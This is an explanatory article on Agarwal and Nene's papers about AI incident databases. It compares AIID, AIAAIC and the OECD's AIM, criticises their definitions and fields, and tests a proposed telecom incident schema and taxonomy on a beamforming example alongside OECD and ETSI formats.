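# Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene on standardising AI incident reporting and incident databases

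## The authors, the papers and the databases they examined

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm; some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. AI incident databases collect records of these events so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Avinash Agarwal and Manisha J. Nene, who both work at Indian government institutions, wrote a series of papers in 2024 on the flaws in these databases. They argue that the existing records are too inconsistent to compare and too narrow to cover systems such as telephone networks and power grids, and they propose a common form for recording AI failures in such systems. They have since taken the proposal into Indian telecom law and standards.

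Agarwal wrote the 2024 papers from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) in New Delhi, the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications. TEC publishes the procedure for the mandatory testing and certification of telecom equipment, so it routinely writes specifications for others to meet. Before working on AI incidents, he and Harsh Agarwal published checklists for assessing whether an AI system is fair. Agarwal and Nene (2025) give his address as the Department itself in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, a legal article published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2026.

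Nene works at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology (DIAT) in Pune, which is under the Ministry of Defence. DIAT's *Annual Report* (2024) lists her papers among those by the faculty of its School of Computer Engineering and Mathematical Sciences. The subjects of her papers include covert channels (hidden paths for leaking data out of a computer), quantum search and technology for children with autism.

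### The three papers of 2024

*Addressing AI Risks in Critical Infrastructure: Formalising the AI Incident Reporting Process* was the first of the papers, appearing in July 2024 at CONECCT, a conference on electronics, computing and communication technologies run by the engineers' association IEEE. In later papers, including the legal article, Agarwal and Nene cite it mostly for its finding that a large share of entries in the public databases concerns social media platforms or demographic bias, while few concern technical failures inside critical infrastructure. They have also cited it, alongside a 2023 study by Violet Turri and Rachel Dzombak, for the point that no federal government ran an incident database, which left reporting to public sources with no mandatory disclosure and no process for validating reports.

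Agarwal and Nene (2024) presented *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* in New Delhi on 23 October at Kaleidoscope, the academic conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecom standards. The paper compares the two databases that accept incidents from the public, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository. They had considered four databases, but dropped the AI Litigation Database because it tracks court cases and the AI Vulnerability Database because it catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, which may never have harmed anyone. They submitted an incident to each of the remaining two to see how the procedure worked, and downloaded the public data. They identified nine gaps and made a recommendation for each.

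The third paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), first appeared at another IEEE conference, PuneCon 2024. The arXiv preprint is dated 28 January 2025, which is why citations give both years.

Three terms in the paper's title need defining. A schema is the list of fields that every record in a database must include, such as the date, the place, the developer of the system and the people it harmed. A taxonomy is the fixed set of categories allowed as values for a field. Suppose three people report failures at mobile operators, and under "sector" one writes "telecom", another "phone company" and the third "5G". All three have followed the schema, but a search for "telecom" finds only one of the reports. If the taxonomy offered "telecommunications" as the only category for mobile operators, a search for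 it would find all three. Critical digital infrastructure means the networks and systems whose failure disrupts essential services. Agarwal and Nene's examples include central telecom switches, base stations, energy grid control centres and smart meters.

### Why other industries keep incident records

Aviation is the model for AI incident reporting. A single airline may see a particular fault only once in decades, but if every airline reports to a common pool, the whole industry can correct the fault after its first appearance. Agarwal and Nene credit the systematic collection of aviation incidents with continuous improvement of the product and a "drastic reduction in aviation accidents". They cite two studies from 2021 in support, one on voluntary safety reporting and commercial accidents. The causal claim is probably too simple, since engines, pilot training and air traffic control all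 improved over the same decades, but few people in aviation would want to give up the reports.

Cybersecurity incidents are reported for a somewhat different reason. A weakness that an attacker exploits at one company is likely to exist at others, so an early report warns the others, and many countries make such reports compulsory. In the legal article, Agarwal and Nene say that reports of cyberattacks serve mainly to prevent malicious attacks. They want AI incident reports to supply structured data for improving models and avoiding repeat failures, which is closer to the purpose of reporting in aviation.

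*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives two reasons specific to AI for monitoring systems after release. A large model can show unexpected abilities once it is in use, and people deploy the same model across many fields, so it can cause kinds of harm that no pre-release test looked for. Nuclear power, civil aviation and healthcare already have reporting systems of the kind the paper describes.

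The comparison with aviation weakens in two places. First, authorities in aviation and medicine investigate incidents as well as collecting them, as Shaffer Shane notes in *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. An investigation of an AI incident might not find a cause, because Agarwal and Nene concede that with many complex models it may be impossible to establish exactly why the system made a particular biased decision. Second, companies need a catalogue of their own accidents to build better products, but the same catalogue can be used as evidence against them in a product liability claim. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, described this tension to a workshop at the US standards institute NIST as politically challenging.

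### AIID, AIAAIC and AIM

Sean McGregor is executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind AIID. The database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Its founders had trouble choosing a term for what it records before they settled on "incidents", and McGregor went through the rejected terms at the workshop. "Accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific. Anyone can submit an incident. Human editors review each submission before publication, and people and software then classify it.

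AIID counts incidents and reports separately. A report is one account of an event, typically a news article, and a single incident can have many. Agarwal and Nene found 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and 759 that September, when it held over 3,500 reports, or between four and five per incident. By 14 May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, according to McGregor. If the ratio had stayed the same, that would be roughly 1,300 incidents, but the ratio may well have changed.

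The public AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope than AIID. It includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and its entries can involve ordinary algorithms as well as AI. As with AIID, anyone can submit an entry, which the repository reviews before publishing. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents on 5 May 2024. By September, they put the total at 1,009, plus 411 entries that the repository classes as issues. Each database grew by about a hundred incidents over that summer. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that AI incident databases rely mainly on reports from citizens, on volunteers for data entry and on inconsistent donations.

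The AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), developed by an expert group of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software instead of volunteers of this sort. The software gathers public news stories, picks out those that describe AI incidents and classifies them by machine learning. In 2024 AIM took no open submissions. According to the legal article, which draws on the OECD's account of AIM's method as of March 2025, news was still the source. Automated news collection can produce far larger totals than volunteers can. Shaffer Shane put the number of AI safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014 at over 10,000. However, AIM cannot include failures that no journalist heard of. This is Agarwal and Nene's main complaint about AIM, because telecom operators tend to treat their operational failures as commercially sensitive.

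Other collections include the AI Vulnerability Database, which held about 40 entries in 2024, and a world map of helpful and harmful AI, which had not been updated since 2021. The field has since grown, and McGregor estimated in 2026 that about seven organisations track AI or algorithmic incidents and a couple of dozen more work on incident reporting generally.

### Three definitions and one cloud of smog

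Each of the three bodies defines an AI incident in its own way. Agarwal and Nene set the definitions side by side:

- For AIID, it is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which "an AI system is implicated".
- For AIAAIC, it is a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis".
- For the OECD, in its wording of 2023, it is an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm to people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination.

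AIID counts near misses and alleged harms as incidents, while the OECD's definition excludes near misses and requires that the AI system caused the harm. AIAAIC's definition does not explicitly mention harm, but it requires the event to be public.

AIAAIC lists an accusation that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, worsened the smog in Memphis with the gas turbines of a data centre. Agarwal and Nene reject the entry as inaccurate, arguing that the smog is "not an outcome of any AI application". The case also fits AIAAIC's own definition of an incident poorly, since the definition describes a sudden event and smog builds up over time. It seems to belong in the repository as a controversy. Whether it counts as an incident under AIID's wording depends on how broadly "implicated" is read, because the data centre exists to serve AI but nothing a model did caused the harm.

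Read literally, the OECD's definition could include a case that Agarwal and Nene exclude, smog from a data centre used to train a model. Training is part of developing a model, and dirty air is environmental harm. The OECD's 2024 revision, which Agarwal and Nene quote in the legal article, makes the smog even easier to include because it covers harm to which AI development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads". Agarwal and Nene exclude the case on the narrower idea that the AI system's own behaviour must do the damage. That idea is sensible enough for an engineer who wants to fix systems, but none of the definitions includes it.

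The second entry Agarwal and Nene question is a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models. They doubted that it met the OECD's definition, citing the 2023 text. The 2024 revision lists breaches of intellectual property obligations among the harms, so the case would plausibly qualify if the claim succeeded in court. McGregor, who has spent eight years on the question of what counts as an incident, now advises people to specify whether they mean a security, safety or misuse incident instead of relying on the word "incident" alone.

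All three databases would miss some failures however their definitions were worded. Agarwal and Nene are particularly worried about model drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. For example, a model that allocates capacity among base stations might be trained on last year's traffic. If new housing goes up in one district, the model keeps sending capacity elsewhere, and calls in that district drop slightly more often each month. There is no outage and the incident has no clear date, so it is not sudden in AIAAIC's sense. AIM would miss it because it relies on news coverage, and no newspaper reports the problem. AIID would accept a submission, but the operator's own engineers are best placed to write one, and Agarwal and Nene note that operators are often reluctant to disclose such failures because they fear damage to their reputation.

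## Nine gaps in existing databases and nine recommendations

The Kaleidoscope paper compares AIID and AIAAIC as they stood on 5 May 2024, when AIID had 657 entries and AIAAIC had 905. Agarwal and Nene made trial submissions to both databases but report only that the two procedures were similar. Their tables cover submitters, news sources, sectors, countries, data fields and download options. They describe the OECD's AIM but did not analyse its contents, so their findings on "existing" databases apply only to AIID and AIAAIC.

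For each gap they give an observation, an inference and a recommendation:

| Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1. No standard definitions or taxonomies | Standard taxonomies of incidents and harms, by domain, severity, root cause and effect on the UN's development goals |
| 2. Bias, inconsistency and misclassification | Guidelines for regular audits of database quality |
| 3. Insufficient and incompatible data fields | A standard database structure |
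| 4. Little motive to report | Laws and policies, sector by sector, that require or encourage reporting |
| 5. A narrow base of reporters | Standards for automated reporting by AI applications |
| 6. Inadequate data sharing | Protocols for sharing, access control and privacy |
| 7. Under-represented sectors | Sector-specific databases |
| 8. Under-represented countries | Reporting protocols led by ITU, with priority for including developing countries |
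| 9. Lack of awareness | Regular awareness campaigns |

Some of the nine gaps rest on the same evidence, so they are not independent findings. The paper cites the same three doubtful entries as evidence of both missing definitions and misclassification, and the same tables of submitters and newspapers as evidence of both a narrow base of reporters and a lack of awareness.

### Entries that may not be incidents

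To sample what AIAAIC records, Agarwal and Nene filtered it for entries with the year 2024 and the country "Global", and listed six. They doubt whether three of these count as AI incidents. In one, Adobe trained its image generator Firefly on a competitor's images. In another, OpenAI scraped YouTube to train GPT-4. Agarwal and Nene say both concern ethics and possible copyright infringement, and count as AI incidents only under some definitions. The third is about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene blame the authors' ethics and the journals' screening, and say the case does not meet the OECD's definition.

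In the schema paper, Agarwal and Nene object to entries on the Memphis smog, the copyright suit, and industrial waste dumped by a Microsoft data centre.

AIAAIC sets out to record controversies as well as incidents, so it has not misfiled a dispute over training data. But the criticism does apply to anyone who reads 905 as a count of AI failures. Agarwal and Nene come close to doing so when they put that number beside AIID's 657 in a table row headed "Incidents reported".

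The share of doubtful entries among the other 899 could also be much lower than three in six. The six came from a filter for "Global", which tends to select the kind of entry Agarwal and Nene object to, because a story about how a company gathered its training data has no particular location, whereas a car crash does.

The other databases have also included the smog. AIM's entry, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (OECD, 2024), contains an AI-generated explanation that calls the turbines a clear case of indirect environmental harm, though the OECD does not treat AIM's text as its official view. AIID later added *Incident 1144* (AI Incident Database), which concerns an allegation that xAI ran 33 turbines with a permit for 15.

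AIID's written rules have since moved closer to Agarwal and Nene's position. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to leave out stories whose only connection to AI is that the data was destined for AI or that the company involved is in the AI business. Editors following this rule would probably leave out the Firefly entry.

One entry that Agarwal and Nene leave unchallenged, in which ChatGPT "goes crazy" and produces gibberish, reveals a deeper disagreement. AIID's editors would probably reject it, because the guide requires a malfunction to have a documented consequence beyond inconvenience. Agarwal and Nene want to record system failures, whereas AIID is meant to record harm to people. A standard taxonomy would have to include only one of these or label them separately.

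Agarwal and Nene recommend audits to address misclassification. Audits would catch entries that break a database's own rules, but would do less to resolve honest disagreement about how to classify an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) found that better definitions and examples reduce the variation between people classifying the same incident but cannot remove it.

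Some cases have no obviously right answer that an auditor could check an entry against. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues cannot say precisely when that incident began or ended, or whether to count it as one incident or as one for each family.

### The missing fields

AIID and AIAAIC share six fields: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the system's deployer and its developer. The descriptions match only loosely, since the schema paper lists AIAAIC's field as "Description/links" and treats the repository as having no incident summary. AIID also has a field for the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and AIAAIC has twelve fields that AIID lacks, including sector, country, technology and purpose. If the two databases were merged, most columns would be filled only for incidents from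 one of them.

Agarwal and Nene conclude that AIID has no field for the sector or country affected. In the schema paper they add that neither database has fields for severity or cause. They are right about AIID's core record. But AIID also hosts taxonomies, which are sets of extra fields that outside groups fill in for incidents already in the database. Two of these taxonomies contain much of what Agarwal and Nene describe as missing.

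CSET, the Georgetown centre, built one of them. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers about 100 incidents, with fields for sector, location, type of harm, financial cost and severity. Annotators rated the harm negligible in 46 incidents and severe in six. They also sorted causes into three kinds, and an incident could have more than one:

- **Specification** (45 incidents): the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator intended.
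- **Robustness** (35 incidents): the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or its inputs.
- **Assurance** (16 incidents): nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran.

The other taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes in more detail. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage from the news report that supports it. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause is generalisation failure, with 68 incidents. The taxonomy also includes concept drift, which is closely related to the model drift that worries Agarwal and Nene.

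Other researchers had already written about the CSET fields. Turri and Dzombak listed sector, location and severity among AIID's fields on a 2022 conference poster, *Why We Need to Know More*, and Agarwal and Nene cite their 2023 paper of the same title.

The complaint is still partly right, because these fields are blank for most incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications and 188 with GMF classifications, out of more than 750, so each taxonomy left over 70% of the database uncoded. CSET reports a higher total for its own taxonomy, nearly 300 incidents, but it stopped annotating in June 2024.

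According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *List of taxonomies*, each scheme is the responsibility of whoever contributed it, so nobody at AIID was obliged to keep applying them. Software has since applied a third scheme to 988 incidents, according to AIID's *MIT* page. This scheme sorts incidents by type of risk, intent and timing, but has no field for sector or severity.

Agarwal and Nene are right about version numbers, which none of these schemes records. AIID's editors now have a field for the product or model involved, but Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

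A standard database structure would let people merge records, but CSET's experience suggests that it might not make those records more complete. AIID already had columns for severity and cause but lacked the people and facts needed to fill them in. Turri and Dzombak, whose table includes those columns, still concluded that existing records fail to capture the causes and impacts of harm.

### Who submits incidents, and who does not

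Seven submitters account for just over 70% of AIID's incidents, and four named people for about half. Agarwal and Nene take this as a sign that few people report. But the seven submitters are not all individuals, since they include "Anonymous", with 96 incidents from an unknown number of contributors, and AIAAIC, with 25.

Daniel Atherton, who tops the table of submitters with 149 incidents, is the lead editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its *About* page lists Khoa Lam (93) and Kate Perkins (21) as having served as data editors. Together the three entered 40% of the database. Ingrid Dickinson (49) belonged to a CSET team that collected incidents in bulk. An editor who reads a newspaper story and enters it becomes its submitter, so the table mostly measures who did the data entry.

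The sources behind those entries are more varied. Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters and about 1,200 source domains for some 3,300 reports. The eight outlets in Agarwal and Nene's table of leading sources, headed by the *Guardian*, supplied 632 reports, roughly a fifth of that total. All eight publish in English, so the outlook is narrow despite the number of sources.

The short list does reveal a different weakness, AIID's heavy dependence on one person. By 2026 AIID credited Atherton with 902 new incidents, six times his total in the paper, while Lam's total was still 93. More paid editors would help, but none of the nine recommendations mentions them.

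The lack of incentives is a firmer finding. Reporting to both databases is voluntary and unrewarded, and Agarwal and Nene recommend sector-specific laws to require or encourage it. They also suggest that fear of privacy breaches keeps people from reporting, and that industry, academia and the public are "largely unaware" of the databases. Both claims are plausible, but Agarwal and Nene surveyed nobody. They also describe telecom operators keeping failures quiet to protect their reputation. That motive explains the lack of reporting just as well, and an awareness campaign would not change it.

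Turri and Dzombak suggest confidential reporting as an alternative to legal compulsion. Their model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds over a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. AIID accepts anonymous submissions, but it records publicly documented events, so anonymity is of little use to an engineer whose evidence is an internal log.

### Can an AI system report its own failure?

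Agarwal and Nene propose to address the narrow base of reporters with a standard under which AI applications would report incidents automatically, supplementing manual reports. They describe this proposal in a single sentence. But an application can report only what it can measure. A model that allocates network capacity from last year's traffic cannot measure its own drift, because its allocations are still correct for last year's pattern. Something outside the model has to compare the forecast with actual traffic or count dropped calls.

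A telecom operator could build such a monitor, which makes the proposal more promising for networks than for most other uses of AI. A bank would find it harder because it never learns whether the people its lending model turns down would have repaid.

The 16 incidents that CSET put under "assurance" are the worst candidates for self-reporting, since by definition nobody could properly monitor or control those systems. Paeth and colleagues point out more generally that a device's logs may not record the system's behaviour well enough, and that someone may destroy or corrupt them, so facts would be missing even if the law required reporting. Agarwal and Nene also want incident reporting to become part of the AI lifecycle, which would be a sensible place to decide, before a system goes live, what an outside monitor should measure.

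Automation could also produce too many reports. If one faulty model runs at a thousand base stations, a thousand nearly identical reports may arrive. AIID's editors use the category "variant" for separate incidents that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. An automated standard would need a similar category from the start.

### Sharing the data

An API lets one program request data from another. Agarwal and Nene's table lists the API for both databases as "None", which is probably wrong for AIID. AIID's notes for programmers, *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (AIID)*, describe a public, read-only endpoint that answers queries. The notes are undated, but one passage says the database has 1,336 reports, well under half its size in 2024, so the endpoint may well be older than the paper.

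The error matters little. AIID also publishes weekly snapshots in three formats, which is enough for most research. AIAAIC is less open. It offers a Google Sheet, withholds contributors' details and limits its data on harms to premium members. Neither database gives a company a way to share confidential details with a regulator, and Agarwal and Nene's call for access controls and privacy protection would matter most for that kind of sharing.

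### Countries

The USA (424 entries), the UK (59) and China (53) account for 59% of the entries in AIAAIC, while India has 21. Agarwal and Nene infer from this that developing countries are largely missing. They call the problem "demographic" under-representation, though the evidence is geographic.

The country field is an awkward measure of that, because it can record where an incident originated, where it mainly occurred, or both. If a chatbot built in California misled users in Kenya, the entry could appear under the USA. Some of the American share must reflect how many AI systems American companies build and deploy. Still, AIID's own editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be over-represented.

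Agarwal and Nene want UN organisations such as ITU to lead work on common protocols that prioritise developing countries. A protocol alone won't produce incident reports, but ITU could reach telecom regulators in countries whose newspapers AIID's editors seldom read.

### Telecom and the case for sector databases

Agarwal and Nene begin their argument for sector databases by noting that neither telecom nor electricity is among the top seven sectors in AIAAIC. Media and entertainment come first, with 193 entries, followed by automotive and politics. This is weak evidence, because the seventh sector has 35 entries, so telecom could have nearly as many without appearing, and about 40% of the repository lies outside the listed sectors. For AIID, Agarwal and Nene list the leading deployers instead, including Tesla, Facebook and Google, but the listed deployers account for only 27% of incidents.

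CSET's coding of roughly 100 incidents gives a more direct count. Two incidents harmed the communications sector, compared with ten for transportation, using the US government's definition of critical infrastructure. A separate field puts 26 incidents under "information and communication", but that category is much broader than telecom. The sample is small and old, but it supports Agarwal and Nene's claim that few telecom incidents get into the database.

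Nobody knows how many AI failures telecom networks have had, so it is unclear whether they are under-reported. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that such incidents may be rarer in telecom than in consumer sectors, but Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as a lack of incidents.

Their guide also contains a better argument for a telecom database than the Kaleidoscope paper does. Under its rules, outages and degraded service are not ordinarily AI incidents, however many people they affect, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care. AIID's editors would therefore probably reject a report of a model whose drift causes slightly more dropped calls each month. Better publicity would not change this, because such a failure falls outside the database's purpose.

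More databases could fragment incident data further, which Agarwal and Nene themselves name as an obstacle to understanding risk. If a fault in one cloud-hosted model affected both a bank and a mobile operator, two sector databases might record it as unrelated events.

Turri and Dzombak describe a US Federal Aviation Administration system that lets users query 11 aviation databases at once. Paeth and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each known weakness a single identifier. They also see a place for specialised AI databases, and point to one for political deepfakes. A telecom database could work in the same way, but it would need to share core fields and an incident identifier with the general databases so that their records could be merged.

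## The proposed schema and taxonomy

In the schema paper, Agarwal and Nene propose a standard database structure of 30 fields. They reviewed the fields in AIID, AIAAIC and other repositories, kept the useful ones and added those they found missing. They intend the schema for incidents in any sector. A separate taxonomy, which sorts incidents along five dimensions, covers only critical digital infrastructure.

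### The 30 fields

Twenty-six of the fields are public. The other four hold details from the person submitting the report, and readers of the database would not see them.

| Group | Fields | In AIID | In AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event (8) | ID, title, summary, date, location, affected parties, sectors, issues | 5 | 6 |
| The AI application (7) | Name, version, technologies, purposes, deployer, developer, transparency | 2 | 6 |
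| Severity and cause (2) | Severity, causes | 0 | 0 |
| Harm (8) | Physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, human rights | 0 | 5 |
| Link (1) | Web address of a news article or other description | 0 | 1 |
| Submitter (4, redacted) | Name, email, news sources, extra information | – | – |

By this count, AIID has seven of the public fields and AIAAIC has 18. Six are in neither database: application version, severity, cause, property harm, psychological harm and human rights harm.

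Some of these entries are debatable. The two papers differ on whether AIAAIC has a description field, probably because Agarwal and Nene counted "Description/links" only as a link in the schema paper. They also say AIID has no link to a news article, perhaps because they looked only at the incident records and not at the reports attached to them.

The harm fields also involve some guesswork. AIAAIC divides harm to the outside world into individual, societal and environmental harm. Agarwal and Nene credit it with a field for physical harm but not for psychological or human rights harm, though "individual" could cover all three. None of this affects their finding on severity and cause, which AIID covers only through its attached taxonomies.

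The "Issues" field covers concerns about the system, its governance, its technology or the actions of third parties. "Transparency" covers how clear and accountable the application is to the people it affects, and whether they can challenge it. Legal harm means any legal consequence of the incident, such as a fine, so it often falls on the operator rather than its customers.

Hiding the submitter's name is sensible when operators fear for their reputation, and the field for extra information lets an engineer record confidential details. Hiding the news sources achieves little, because the public link can lead to the same article. The schema also has no field for the submitter's connection to the incident, so a reader could not tell whether an account came from the operator's engineer or an annoyed customer.

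### The five dimensions of the taxonomy

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Incident type (6) | Network disruption, service quality degradation, security breach, AI mismanagement, operational failure, predictive maintenance failure |
| Affected system (6) | Core network, edge or access networks, data transmission systems, virtualised or cloud infrastructure, Internet of Things components, physical infrastructure |
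| Severity (4) | Critical, high, moderate, low |
| Cause (4) | AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability, human-related AI errors |
| Harm (8) | The same eight kinds as in the schema |

Agarwal and Nene explain each category with examples instead of a definition. For instance, they list base stations under edge or access networks, smart meters under Internet of Things components, and incorrect allocation of resources under AI mismanagement.

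The taxonomy and the schema do not fully match. The schema has fields for severity, cause and harm, but none for incident type or affected system, though a reporter could perhaps enter these under "issues". It also has a field for sector, but the taxonomy has no list of sectors, so operators could still name theirs in different ways. Adding two fields and one list would easily fix both faults. Completing a single record would have exposed them, but the paper does not include one.

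Predictive maintenance appears as both an incident type and a cause. It means using a model to forecast which equipment is about to fail, so that engineers can replace it first. Suppose the model misses a failing power supply and a base station goes down. A coder could classify the incident as a predictive maintenance failure caused by a predictive maintenance error, but the cause would add almost nothing to the type. The record would not show whether the sensors were faulty, the model had been trained on different equipment, or an engineer had ignored an alert. Another coder might reasonably choose "network disruption" as the type, because the list of types includes both effects on the service and activities that went wrong.

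Some harm categories also overlap. The schema defines physical harm as injury to people, but its examples include damage to infrastructure, and the taxonomy has a separate category for damaged property. A regulator's fine could count as economic harm, which includes penalties for non-compliance, or as legal harm, which includes fines for data protection breaches. If the database let coders select both, some losses would be counted twice across the totals for each kind of harm.

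### A beamforming model that favours one path

Agarwal and Nene's legal article contains a good test case for the schema and taxonomy. They take it from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for mobile radio networks. A mobile base station uses beamforming to steer its radio signal towards each user instead of spreading it evenly, and an AI model can do the steering. In the example, engineers collect training data in a square area, but most of it comes from users moving along one diagonal path. They test the model on more data from the same path, and it appears to work perfectly. Once in service, it gives people elsewhere in the square a worse signal.

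Real networks could produce the same bias without anyone choosing a diagonal. The equipment maker Ericsson, which Agarwal and Nene also cite, points out that past investment gives some areas better infrastructure and different usage data. A model trained on such data may work well only in those areas, leaving rural or poorer users with worse service.

Suppose an operator finds the fault after a year and reports it. Its staff can fill in the title, summary, location and sector straight away. They know who developed and deployed the model, which version was running and what it was for. They can list the access network as the affected system, since the base station is part of it. Transparency is easy to describe too, because customers didn't know a model was steering their signal and had no way to object.

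Other fields are harder:

- **Date.** The schema requires the exact date of the incident, but the poor service began when the model went live and continued until someone noticed. There is no field for an end date.
- **Affected parties.** "Users away from the path" is accurate, but the operator may not know how many there were. Some would have moved to another network or blamed their phones.
- **Incident type.** The case is a degradation of service quality. It is also AI mismanagement, whose examples include faulty AI decisions, and the paper does not say whether a coder may choose both.
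- **Link.** No newspaper covered the fault, so this field stays empty unless the operator publishes its own account.
- **Harm.** A call to an ambulance might have failed somewhere off the path. If the badly served districts are mostly poor, the case may also involve discrimination. The operator would need to investigate both possibilities before it could complete the harm fields.

Severity is even more awkward, because the grades mostly measure the extent of an outage. A nationwide outage is critical, a regional one is moderate and a brief slowdown is low. The beamforming fault probably fits best under "partial service degradation", one of the examples for moderate. But if the same model steers signals across the country, a coder could argue for "major service degradation", which is graded high.

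Duration also has little effect on the grades. An outage that cuts off two million customers for half an hour removes one million customer-hours of service. A fault that gives 3,000 customers a poor signal for a year affects over 26 million customer-hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a weak signal is better than none, but a nationwide outage would rank far above the beamforming fault regardless of how long either lasted.

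The four causes do not include bias in the training data. The engineers did not misconfigure any setting and nobody attacked the system, so the case has to go under "human-related AI errors", whose examples are design flaws and oversight errors. That label is defensible, since people chose the data, but it groups the case with every other kind of design mistake. An engineer at another operator could not search by cause for past cases of skewed training data.

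Model drift fits even less well. A model that drifts may have been well designed for the conditions in which it was trained. One could blame the operator's staff for failing to monitor it, but that would explain why the problem lasted rather than why it arose. A database of telecom AI failures should at least be able to count cases of bias and drift, and the omission is surprising because Agarwal and Nene use both in the legal article to show that AI incidents need different treatment from cyberattacks.

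### Uncertain causes and untested categories

Even with better categories, coders would still struggle to find out what happened. Paeth and colleagues, who edit AIID, report that the cause, severity and extent of harm and the technical details of a system are often uncertain. Some facts can never be recovered, and others, such as the exact configuration of a company's model, exist but are not available to editors.

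Causes are also hard to establish because nobody can observe whether a harm would still have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, adds that a system can go wrong at many points after its release, including when its owner updates the data, retrains the model or responds to an earlier incident.

A telecom operator is better placed than most to find out whether an AI model caused an incident. It can replace the beamforming model with a conventional method in some cells and compare the signal with that in similar cells still using the model. A court cannot rerun a sentencing to see what effect a biased risk score had. This seems a good reason to collect causes from operators directly, though the comparison takes time and operators would have to submit early reports without it.

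The schema has no equivalent of the "known" and "potential" labels in AIID's GMF taxonomy, which Paeth and colleagues say experts can upgrade or downgrade as they learn more. With a similar marker, the operator could enter skewed training data as a potential cause in the first week and confirm it after the comparison. The marker would also help with recording intangible harms such as discrimination, because the editors find it hard to tell whether such a harm occurred or only could have.

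It is not known how well the categories work in practice. Agarwal and Nene write that a system failure previously reported in AIID "is now captured with precise details", but they do not recode a real incident to demonstrate this. They also did not have two people classify the same incidents separately and compare the results. Such a test has to account for agreement by chance. If two coders gave the same severity grade to 70% of incidents, and chance alone would have produced 40% agreement, they would have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Judging by the beamforming case, agreement would probably be lower for type and severity than for affected system.

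### How other reporting formats compare

Several organisations have been working on general reporting formats since Agarwal and Nene wrote the schema paper. In *AI Incidents*, written for CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out nine components of a mandatory incident report. They suggest a list of technical factors, including training data bias and model drift, the two causes missing from the telecom taxonomy. They put non-technical factors, such as weak governance or misuse, in a separate list, which would help investigators distinguish accidents from deliberate harm.

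Dixon and Frase also break severity into seven factors instead of assigning a single grade. These include how long the harm lasted, how many people were exposed, whether it fell disproportionately on one group and whether those affected could opt out. The factors suit the beamforming case well, because customers off the path had a poor signal for a year and could not choose another way of steering it. But a regulator cannot tell from seven factors which of two incidents to deal with first, and Dixon and Frase leave the design of an overall severity rating to later work.

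The OECD's format has gone furthest as a basis for international standards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID and AIM. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

- the title
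- a description
- the AI system's relation to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The date is optional and refers to the first known occurrence, which makes a gradual failure easier to report.

An operator could record the beamforming fault in this format fairly easily. One criterion covers incidents linked to training data, with space for a short explanation. Another classifies how the system relates to the incident, and its "human error" category explicitly includes a developer who trains a model on flawed data. Drift has no category of its own, but a reporter could describe it under the criterion for incidents linked to the model. Severity is no easier to grade than in the telecom taxonomy, since the options run from "hazard" to "disaster" and the operator would still have to decide whether a year of poor signal was serious.

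The OECD's list also includes several useful items that Agarwal and Nene leave out, such as the number of people affected, how widely the system was deployed, how to reproduce the incident and, most importantly, what action was taken afterwards. If a database is meant to let one operator learn from another's failure, recording the remedy is at least as valuable as recording the harm.

Two standards bodies have since built on the OECD framework:

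| Format | Data fields | Mandatory fields | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nene's schema | 30 | Not specified | Conference paper, 2024 |
| OECD common framework | 29 | 7 | Published in 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 158 | 30 | 8 | Published in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | 36 in the working draft | Not yet settled | Under development, due October 2027 |

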